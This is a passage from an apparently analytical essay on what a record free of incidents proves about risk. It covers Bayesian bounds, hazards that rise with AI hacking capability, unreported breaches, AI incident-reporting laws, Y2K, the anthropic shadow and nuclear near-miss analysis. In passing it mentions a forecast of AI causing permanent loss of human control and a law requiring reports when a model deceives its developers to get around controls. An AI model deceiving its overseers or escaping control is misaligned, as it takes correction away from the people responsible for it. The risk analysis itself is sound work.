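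*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a way to work with such a partial statement, which its developers call conservative Bayesian inference. It considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that leads to the most cautious conclusion. Suppose a regulator is confident to degree θ that the hazard is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a somewhat higher value, p. In the most cautious prior, all the favourable belief sits exactly at ε, and all the rest sits just above p, where an unacceptable hazard is most likely to produce a clean record. After T months without an incident, the odds that the hazard is acceptable are:

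θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)T)

For example, if ε is 0.01 a month and p is 0.05, a regulator who starts out 80% confident that the hazard is at most 0.05 needs about 39 months without a failure to become 95% confident. One who starts at 90% needs 19 months, and one who starts at 50% needs 74. The rule of three gives 60 months whatever the regulator believed at the start, though its 95% has a different meaning.

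According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), fairly high initial confidence could reduce the testing a self-driving car needs to a feasible amount. But Littlewood and Strigini say that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and they doubted that software developers usually had one. AI developers are in a worse position, because nobody can determine from a large model's parameters how it will behave in new situations.

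The method can also guide a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company first puts a few cars on the road and adds more as safe driving accumulates. Each stage provides the evidence for the next, and few people are exposed to the risk while evidence of safety is limited.

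### "Proven in use"

Engineers often argue that a component is safe because it is "proven in use", meaning it has worked for years in other products. The argument can be good, but it relies on the new system resembling the old one and working in similar conditions.

Littlewood and Strigini describe two ways that judging a new product by the record of older ones can go wrong. The old record may be too short, which is the problem the rule of three measures. The new product may also differ from the old ones in a way that matters, in which case a longer record does not help. They knew of no measure of software similarity that would settle the matter. Even an unchanged program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another because people use it differently. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini making the same point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which assumes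 that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's service has expanded over time, so its 271 million miles do not all come from the same driving conditions.

Developers replace their AI models every few months, and customers connect the same model to new tools and accounts. Two years of safe conversation with a chatbot are weak evidence that it will be safe once it can send payments.

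Some engineers do carry evidence over from one version to the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites work that uses a car's safe driving before a software change to support claims about its safety afterwards, if there is reason to believe the change was an improvement. This is often reasonable for cars, because a car that drives better should crash less. It is much less reasonable for misuse, because improving a model can also increase the hazard. For example, a model that writes better software may also be better at breaking into it.

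### When the hazard is rising

Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. After 100 days of feeding, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of another meal at 101/102. The estimate would have risen with each meal and been highest on the morning the chicken died. The arithmetic is correct, but the owner was fattening the chicken to eat it, so each meal brought its death closer. The chicken needed some knowledge of farming, which more mornings of observation would not have provided. However, a chicken that expected to die every morning would have been wrong on every day but the last.

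To see what a rising hazard does to a clean record, suppose that it doubles every D months and has now reached λ₀. It was half as large D months ago and a quarter as large D months before that. At a time s months before today, the hazard was λ₀ × 2^(−s/D). Adding this up over the past T months gives the cumulative hazard:

λ₀ × (D / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/D))

If the hazard had been constant, the total would have been λ₀ × T, so the part of the formula that multiplies λ₀ is the number of months at today's hazard to which the record is equivalent. As T grows, the final bracket approaches 1, so even an endless record without failures is equivalent to no more than D/ln 2 months, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. Much earlier months add almost nothing because the hazard was then so low that having no failures was nearly certain anyway.

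One estimate is that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete has been doubling every 4.7 months. If D is 4.7 months, the limit is about 6.8 months, and 36 quiet months count as about 6.7. Dividing 3 by 6.7 gives an upper bound on today's hazard of about 0.44 a month, instead of 0.083. If the hazard stayed at 0.44, the chance of an incident within a month would be about 36%, compared with 8% at 0.083.

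| Months without an incident | Bound if the hazard is constant | Months the record is worth if the hazard doubles every 4.7 months | Bound on today's hazard in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 5.6 | 0.53 |
| 36 | 0.083 | 6.7 | 0.44 |
| 120 | 0.025 | 6.8 | 0.44 |

These are upper bounds, so the true hazard could be far lower or even zero. The table shows only that the bound stays at or above 0.44, however long the record without failures lasts.

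A growing hazard changes expectations about the future even more. With a constant hazard, someone with no prior opinion should give even odds that 36 quiet months will be followed by another 36. If the hazard keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the next 4.7 months contain about as much cumulative hazard as the entire past, so the same person should give even odds of only another 4.7 quiet months.

A quiet year is also weaker evidence between the analyst's two hypotheses if the hazard has been rising. If the monthly chance of a major attack is now either 10% or 1%, and has been doubling every 4.7 months in both cases, a quiet year lowers the analyst's probability for the more dangerous hypothesis from 50% to roughly 37%. With a constant hazard, it would fall to 24%.

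Tying the hazard to measured capability is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has shown that it holds. A model that can complete hacking tasks twice as long does not necessarily make a serious attack twice as likely. Attackers still need a motive and a target, and many take time to adopt new tools. Defenders also use the same models to find and repair flaws. But the assumption could instead understate how fast the hazard grows, since a modest gain in capability might remove the last obstacle to a new kind of attack.

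The bound depends heavily on how fast the hazard grows. If the hazard doubles every year, 36 quiet months count as about 15, and the bound is 0.20 a month. Someone who thinks defenders are winning can apply the same method to a falling hazard. If the hazard halves every year, the 36 months count as about 121, because the record includes a period when the danger was much greater than it is now, and the bound drops to 0.025 a month. People who agree about the record can therefore reach bounds that differ nearly twentyfold. To settle their disagreement, they would need evidence about attackers and defenders, because the quiet record is compatible with all of these trends.

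Butler and Finelli noted in 1993 that if a failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period of interest, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant rate. For AI, the period of most interest is usually the next one, which nobody can test yet.

### Thresholds and new models

Some harms may be impossible until a model reaches a certain level of capability. For instance, a model might be useless for a particular attack until it can complete every step without help. If no such attack has happened, and someone would have noticed one, the threshold is probably above the capability of today's best model. But the record doesn't show how far above, because it would look the same whether the threshold was just beyond that model or ten years away.

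Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a threshold exists, and that if it does, it is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps in capability. Each step then has a 5% chance of being the dangerous one. If seven steps pass without harm, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that a threshold lies ahead from 50% to 23%. But it raises the probability that the very next step is the dangerous one from 5% to 7.7%, because fewer places remain where the threshold could be. The same record therefore supports both sceptics who say the overall risk has fallen and opponents who say the risk from the next model has risen.

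Gan's paper on slowing AI development uses a related distinction from Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with the size of the advance. If a company pauses development, it adds no step hazard during the pause, but state hazard continues to build up.

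A clean record is measured in time for the danger of using a model, but in number of introductions for step hazard, the chance that introducing a new generation causes a disaster. Suppose a company has introduced five new generations of its model in 36 months without a disaster. For step hazard, that is five trials. If the chance of disaster is the same each time, solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 45% on that chance. Keeping the fifth model in service for another year adds evidence about the danger of using that model, but none about the danger of introducing the sixth.

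Gan also works through a scenario in which almost all the danger comes late. It covers the 18 months from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, is 75%. That figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan notes that other forecasters and surveys of AI researchers put the risk much lower. The monthly hazard climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

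Even on these very pessimistic assumptions, the first 15 months have about a 71% chance of passing without a catastrophe. Someone who initially gave the scenario a 50% probability, and expected no danger if it was false, would still give it 41% after 15 months without a catastrophe. If the scenario were correct, the chance of a catastrophe in the remaining three months would be about 65%.

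## Harms that go unrecorded or are prevented

The bounds in the previous section assume that every failure would have been recorded and that nobody was working to prevent one. Both assumptions may be wrong for AI. Investigators can miss a harm or fail to connect it with AI, and precautions can keep a real danger from causing harm. A disaster that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it, which has led some philosophers to doubt that even humanity's long survival is good evidence that such disasters are unlikely.

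### From a break-in to the incident record

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to get into a company's network and steal its customers' data. The detection probability is the product of the chances of three steps. Say the company has a 50% chance of noticing the break-in, its investigators then have a 40% chance of tracing the theft to AI, and the company has a 50% chance of disclosing what they found:

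0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

None of the three chances is especially low, yet nine in ten such thefts would go unrecorded. With a detection probability of 10%, a year without a recorded attack lowered the analyst's probability only from 50% to 47%. The upper bound given by the rule of three also rises tenfold, so after 36 months with no recorded attack, the true rate could be as high as 0.83 attacks a month instead of 0.083.

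Nobody has measured these chances for AI-assisted attacks, but there is some evidence about each step. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, publishes figures on dwell time, which is how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all investigations, and in the rest someone else alerted them.

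Because of these delays, the latest months of any record are incomplete. If intruders face a constant daily chance of discovery and the median dwell time is 122 days, only about 22% of the intrusions that began in the past 90 days will have been discovered. With a median of 14 days, the figure is 78%. Both percentages leave out intruders who are never found. These intruders have no measured dwell time and so don't affect the median, which means a short median does not show that victims catch most intruders.

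Companies can also lose the evidence of how an attack was done when an intruder goes undetected for a long time. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that in some cases gave intruders access to network equipment for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder, they may have deleted the records of the original break-in, along with any sign that an AI agent carried it out.

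Some attacks leave traces of AI. Kutscher mentions malicious programs that send questions to a language model while they run, and one that looks for AI tools on the victim's computer and uses them to search for configuration files. Investigators can find these because the attacker used AI during the attack. If the attacker used a model a week earlier to find the flaw or to write a script for a fraudulent phone call, the victim's network may hold no evidence of it. The model's developer might have a log of the conversation, but not if the attacker ran an open-weight model.

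Mandiant's investigators spent more than 500,000 hours on break-ins in 2025, and their overall judgement supports the sceptics. Kutscher writes that the firm does not consider 2025 to be the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI", and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. Such experienced investigators are unlikely to have missed a large wave of attacks run by AI. They could more easily have missed AI's contribution to other attacks, since an employee who falls for a lure written by a model also counts as a human failure. The judgement also predates the attacks by AI agents that the NCSC described in the autumn of 2026.

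Outsiders know least about the disclosure step, because a company that keeps a break-in secret usually keeps its reasons secret too. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, describes a related obstacle. Contracts often prevent an AI developer and the company that uses its model from seeing each other's data, so when something goes wrong, neither can trace the cause and each can plausibly blame the other.

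All three chances probably rise with the size of the attack. If AI agents shut down a large hospital, the staff would notice, the government would send its best investigators, and journalists would ask what they found. With chances of 95%, 60% and 90%, the detection probability would be about 51%. Poor recording is therefore a much better explanation for a lack of recorded small incidents than for a lack of recorded disasters. Poor recording also doesn't show that hidden incidents exist. With a detection probability of 10%, five recorded thefts suggest that about fifty occurred, but if there are no recorded thefts, the simplest estimate is still zero, although the low detection probability raises the upper bound.

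### What databases and reporting laws capture

According to Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, news outlets have recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. The Future Society says that incidents still surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Databases that rely on these sources are good at collecting publicly embarrassing incidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to someone whose family then speaks to a reporter, but they tend to miss thefts that a company settles quietly and harms spread so thinly that no victim has a story to tell. Their totals also rise when journalists become more interested in AI, whether or not AI is doing more harm.

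The databases and the laws also differ in what they count. The experts at The Future Society's meeting found that definitions differ on whether to include near misses. Some definitions also cover only malfunctions, which excludes a fraudster's deepfake because the software worked as intended. Two databases could therefore have very different totals for the same year even if neither contained an error.

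Shaffer Shane argues that the British government should not have to learn about new kinds of harm from the news, and proposes that it begin by reporting incidents in its own use of AI. For example, public bodies use AI in decisions about benefits, where an error can hurt someone who never learns that AI was involved.

Several governments now require AI developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include loss of control of a model that results in injury or death, and harm from a catastrophe, for which the law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is injured, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their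 controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law would almost certainly not cover the theft of customer data in the example above.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It too targets catastrophic risks from the largest developers, so it will produce faster reports of extreme events but few reports of ordinary AI-assisted crime.

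The European Union's AI Act sets a lower bar for harm. It requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These include a single death, serious harm to someone's health or to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An indirect link to the AI system is enough, so a ransomware attack that injured hospital patients could qualify even if the damage was far below California's threshold. The data theft might qualify if it infringed EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An attack that defenders stopped in time would generally not qualify.

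All three laws put the duty on the developer, who may know nothing about the incident. The company that lost its data knows about the theft but may not know which model the thief used, or even that the thief used one. California also lets members of the public submit reports but does not require them to. None of this helps much when the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer. The laws make disclosure more likely, but even raising its chance from 50% to 100% in the example above would only double the detection probability to 20%, because investigators would still miss half the thefts and fail to connect most of the rest with AI.

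Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a broader trigger for incident reports. A developer would have to explain in writing, before releasing a model, why it poses no threat to national security. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without security training to exploit a software flaw. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened one of these claims, even if the event did no damage. Ortega points out that the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research also cover events that fall short of a disaster. Such a rule would give regulators evidence sooner, but only about threats that the developer's claims covered.

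### The Year 2000 problem

Even a complete record can mislead when the people who feared a harm prevented it. Successful prevention removes the best evidence that it was needed, a problem often called the prevention paradox. The standard example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. Many experts expected failures in banking, power supply and air traffic control. Estimates of the worldwide cost of preparing range from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to as much as $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory".

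Engineers who repaired systems for the year 2000 had good evidence that the fault was real. In a Gulf Times article, the software engineer Martyn Thomas describes a medical screening program that had worked for a decade but gave wrong results from January 2000, so women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. Thomas estimates that the repairs prevented tens of thousands of failures. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise judged that serious social disruption could have occurred without the progress of the preceding six months.

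The economist John Quiggin had doubted the Y2K danger in newspaper columns before 2000. In *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), he argues that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted, and that most organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. His best evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and dealt only with critical systems, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and some governments planned to evacuate embassy staff from Eastern Europe. All these countries entered 2000 about as smoothly as the United States did.

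The lack of serious Y2K failures surprised some of the people in charge of the repairs. "We expected there to be some significant blowouts," said Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, in the Cult Education Institute's copy of *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that organisations that did little and escaped were lucky, like uninsured people whose houses don't burn down. It also noted that insurers, who assess risks for a living, had refused to cover Y2K except on nearly impossible terms.

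Luck could reasonably explain why one company avoided serious failure without repairs, but it is a poor explanation for whole countries. Suppose an unrepaired organisation had a 10% chance of a serious failure and repairs cut this to 0.1%. If failures were independent, fifty repaired organisations would have a 95% chance of avoiding any serious failure, while fifty unrepaired ones would have only about a 0.5% chance. The repaired group would almost certainly have got through the new year without serious failures whether the danger was real or imaginary, so the unrepaired group's results are a much better test.

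The comparison is still imperfect, because the unrepaired group may have benefited from repairs made elsewhere. If an American company corrected a program and sent the new version to its customers, Italian offices received it too. Quiggin considers a version of this argument and replies that Australia should then have saved its money and done what Italy did. This is a good argument against Australia's spending, but it does not show that the original correction was unnecessary. Italy's experience is evidence about the value of checking everything locally, and much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had made repairs.

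Defenders of the repairs also said that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this claim absurd in Italy's case. He adds that, if the usual account of the problem was right, countries with older machines and programs should have had more trouble with two-digit years.

Quiggin also argues that the answer was visible beforehand. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, and most of the rest in 2000. Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. Under the more cautious rule of three, zero failures in 1999 are compatible with an expected number of up to three. If Gartner's proportions were right, that would allow for between five and six in 2000, still far from the collapse that some people feared.

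However, in surveys before the new year, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them. Some people concluded that the fault was everywhere. The US government's Y2K council, which Quiggin quotes, concluded that companies could fix most of the faults before anyone was inconvenienced. Both conclusions are probably correct. The fault was real and widespread, as the engineers said, but most organisations could have coped with it for much less money, as Quiggin argued.

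### Telling prevention from the absence of danger

The most direct way to settle a dispute over whether repairs prevented harm is to examine the system before the feared date. In December 1999, *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reported on the computer systems of Cambridge University, whose more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges resembled a broad sample of small and medium-sized businesses. Anderson complained that many organisations had spent a fortune on the problem but refused to share what they found. A company could also run an old copy of its software with the clock set forward and see what broke. If engineers publish what each fault they repair would have done, nobody has to guess afterwards whether the repairs mattered.

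Few people had a reason to collect this evidence. As Quiggin explains, a manager who recommended waiting would have been blamed for any failure, while one who overspent could credit the spending if nothing went wrong. The Australian government later published a 17-page report that did not compare the costs and benefits of the national effort, which had cost an estimated A$12 billion. A safety programme is much easier to evaluate if its managers say in advance what they expect to happen where it does not apply.

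Open-weight models offer a comparison of this kind for AI. They can help test whether companies' safeguards against biological weapons on closed models are why no attack has happened. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. If models this capable were enough to make attacks likely, attackers could have used this one with its safeguards removed. The lack of attacks since then is therefore weak evidence that other obstacles, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, have provided much of the protection. It is weak because very few people want to carry out such an attack, and those who do may need years to prepare. It also doesn't apply to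 more capable models that have no open-weight equivalent yet.

### The anthropic shadow

Y2K preparations could be judged partly by looking at Italy, which prepared less, but no such comparison is possible for a disaster that kills everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that history makes such disasters look less likely than they are, because people can only observe a history in which they survived.

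Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose the probability of one in a given period is P = 0.5, and that humanity's chance of surviving it is Q = 0.1. Now imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. About 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those, so there are observers on 550 planets. Only 50 of the 550, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. The general formula for this ratio is:

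(1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that nobody could survive. They criticise a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years, but nobody would be here to make that argument if one of those collisions had destroyed the Earth.

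The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that long survival is evidence that the risk is low. He argues that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. In one of his examples, a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but that isn't evidence for or against the diet, because anyone who had died would not have been included. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Thomas thinks humanity's survival is more like the second case.

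Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They compare two possible probabilities of an eruption per period: 1/11, the frequency they observe, and 1/2. Given that they survived, one eruption in eleven periods is about 3.9 times as probable under 1/2 as under 1/11, because where eruptions are frequent, most survivors are those who had few. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all eleven periods was about 281 times as probable under 1/11. The combination of surviving and seeing one eruption is therefore about 72 times (281/3.9) as probable under 1/11. The survivors should trust the frequency they observe, and more so the longer their history.

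*Anthropic Shadow* is nevertheless right about the average planet. Where eruptions are common, the few surviving observers will underestimate how often they happen. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay from 2022, accepts this but argues that observers should not adjust their estimates for it, because such observers are very rare and someone who has survived a long time is probably not one of them.

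Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies Earth's history from a distance and is in no danger from its eruptions. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so the shadow does not affect her, and she should clearly use the observed frequency. Jack, a human living at the same time, knows all the same facts about Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why he should reach a different estimate merely because he is Jack. Some philosophers would disagree because they think a person's own existence is special evidence about how many observers there are, and Thomas acknowledges that this wider question is contentious.

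Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival to limit the risk from all natural causes combined. Their method is the rule of three with a stricter standard. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate is μ a year, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ), which falls to one in a million when μ is 0.000069. They therefore consider it nearly certain that the natural risk is below 1 in 14,000 a year. Ruling out every rate that gives survival less than a 10% chance lowers the bound to 1 in 87,000. Applying the same 10% standard to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

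Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the anthropic shadow could distort these figures. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language and science, in which case anyone able to study the question would find a long history behind them, however high the risk had been. In their simplest model, where this ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the bounds change by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely each century, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually quickly and would look back on a short history. The long record becomes uninformative only if it was practically impossible to develop science early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because people in some parts of Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even their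 small correction is a mistake, because it treats the development of observers as given and so discards part of the evidence. Both sides still agree that natural extinction is very unlikely in any given year.

These bounds do not limit the risk from AI, because they cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that the bounds offer no similar guarantee for new technologies. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years without advanced AI is not evidence about how dangerous AI is, and neither are the decades without harm before anyone could build the machine that Good described.

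The anthropic shadow also cannot explain why there have been few moderate incidents. When survival is certain, Q is 1 and the ratio in the formula is 1, so the estimate is not distorted. When P is 0.5, an event with a 1% chance of killing everyone distorts the estimate by only about half a percent. A cyberattack that closed every hospital in Britain would leave tens of millions of witnesses. Someone who believes that such attacks are likely has to explain their absence by effective defences or by a danger that has only recently become serious.

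## What near misses show

When there are no disasters to study, investigators can study near misses. Nuclear engineers have done this since 1979 by estimating how close each event came to disaster. But near misses are easy to misread because they ended without one.

### Accident precursors

In the 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had almost no reactor accidents to learn from. Its main estimate of the risk, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, came from models of how a plant's equipment could fail. In 1978 a review committee recommended applying such models to things that had gone wrong at plants. The agency began doing this in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

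The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) explains the method. Analysts enter a real event into a model of the plant where it happened. They treat equipment that failed as certain to fail, but give equipment that worked its usual chance of failing, because it might not work next time. The model then calculates the chance that an event beginning this way would damage the reactor's core.

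For example, suppose a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water. A backup pump fails 1 time in 100, a separate injection system fails 1 time in 50, and the operators fail to find another source of water 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, the chance of core damage is:

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00002

Now suppose the backup pump fails to start and the injection system saves the core. The analyst replaces 0.01 with 1:

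1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

The event therefore had a 1 in 500 chance of ending in core damage, although nothing was harmed. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this chance is at least about one in a million. If it is at least 1 in 1,000, the NRC reports the event to Congress as a "significant precursor".

Sometimes equipment breaks when nobody needs it. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted, so a broken pump can count as a precursor even if the plant ran normally all month.

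Precursors can reassure a regulator as well as alarm one. Suppose a country's reactors have run for a combined 500 years without core damage. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of an accident in the next reactor-year is 1/502, or about 0.002. Suppose the record also contains ten events like the one above and one worse event that had a 0.1 chance of leading to core damage. Together, these events give an expected 0.12 accidents in 500 years, or 0.00024 a year, about an eighth of Laplace's figure. A regulator who has looked hard for near misses and found few serious ones has better grounds for confidence than one who knows only that there have been no accidents.

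In the first assessment, analysts read about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004). From these the NRC estimated that each reactor had between a 0.0017 and a 0.0045 chance of severe core damage a year, at least thirty times the 1975 study's estimate of about 0.00005. Three events accounted for much of the estimated risk: Three Mile Island, an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, and a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to check for air leaks. The last two did not damage a core, but the NRC later listed their chances of doing so as 0.3 and 0.4.

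The method needs honest reports and a good model of the plant. Sattison describes compliance with reporting as "virtually absolute" because US law requires nuclear companies to report such failures and NRC inspectors work at every plant. The models have been harder to get right. The NRC changed the models and its rules for selecting events so often that Sattison warns against inferring an overall trend in risk from the results.

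### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the new Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was still working up to full power when a false signal cut the flow of water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor system rose. A relief valve opened nine times to release it and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. After about twenty minutes the operators realised what was happening and closed another valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at low power, and its core was unharmed.

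Eighteen months later, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater, and its relief valve stuck open too. The reactor was nearly identical, Devanney points out in *A Little Background*, but it had been running at almost full power. The operators left the valve open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

At both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling because an instrument suggested that the system had too much water. Derivan was the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse, and the title of his account, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, suggests that the problem went beyond a few careless people. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, had warned in internal memos that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the company never passed the warning on to Three Mile Island.

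The NRC's list puts the chance of core damage in the 1977 event at 1 in 1,000, which seems low for something that happened again so soon with a much worse result. That could have been bad luck, but a calculation can also underestimate the risk if it treats an operator's mistake as a rare lapse when the training makes it likely. In the example above, raising the operators' failure rate from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 increases the chance of core damage from 0.002 to 0.018.

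Davis-Besse appears on the list seven times between 1977 and 2002, but its core was never damaged. That is consistent with the seven estimates, which add up to only about 0.05 expected accidents.

### How people judge a narrow escape

A near miss is both worrying and reassuring, because one safeguard failed and another held. Whether it should make people more worried overall depends on what they knew before.

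Suppose a company has faced eight attempted break-ins, and its outer defences stopped them all. Laplace's rule gives a 1/10 chance that the next attacker gets past them. The inner defences have never faced an attacker, so the rule gives them an even chance of failing, and the chance of a complete break-in is 5%. A ninth attacker then gets past the outer defences, but the inner ones hold. The estimated chance of failure rises to 2/11 for the outer defences and falls to 1/3 for the inner ones, so the chance of a complete break-in rises to about 6%.

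Another company's outer defences have failed in five of ten attempted break-ins, and its inner defences have held each time. If the outer defences fail again and the inner ones hold, the estimated chance of a complete break-in falls from 7.1% to 6.7%. A near miss is therefore most worrying when people had trusted the safeguard that failed.

People take comfort from near misses too readily. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Although chance had helped to prevent failure in the near miss, participants rated that manager about as highly as the successful one and significantly higher than the one who failed.

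In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants had used Bayes' rule to lower their estimate of the danger. That did not seem to explain the result, because participants felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. Giving managers more accurate probabilities may therefore not be enough to correct the mistake.

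In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more cautious when they interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened.

Many near misses never reach a manager. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* reports that only 33% of 349 surveyed nurses correctly recognised a near miss, and about half rarely or never reported one. A rise in reports can be a good sign. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

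### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years that these seals could be damaged in flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that staff had followed the agency's procedures at each step, although many people had concluded that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated and decided that the joint was still safe, and NASA went on flying. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what earlier shuttles had survived. The limits of acceptable damage widened a little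 at a time, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch. Engineers usually had to show that a launch was safe, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, later testified that this time it was "up to us to prove" that launching was unsafe, as Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* recounts. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation.

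Better use of the near misses would have strengthened the engineers' case. The people on the call compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. It found damage on three of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

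### Fixed accident ratios

Some safety managers use a much simpler method than the NRC's. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. If that ratio were fixed, a company could estimate its risk of a disaster by counting small accidents, and reduce the risk by preventing them.

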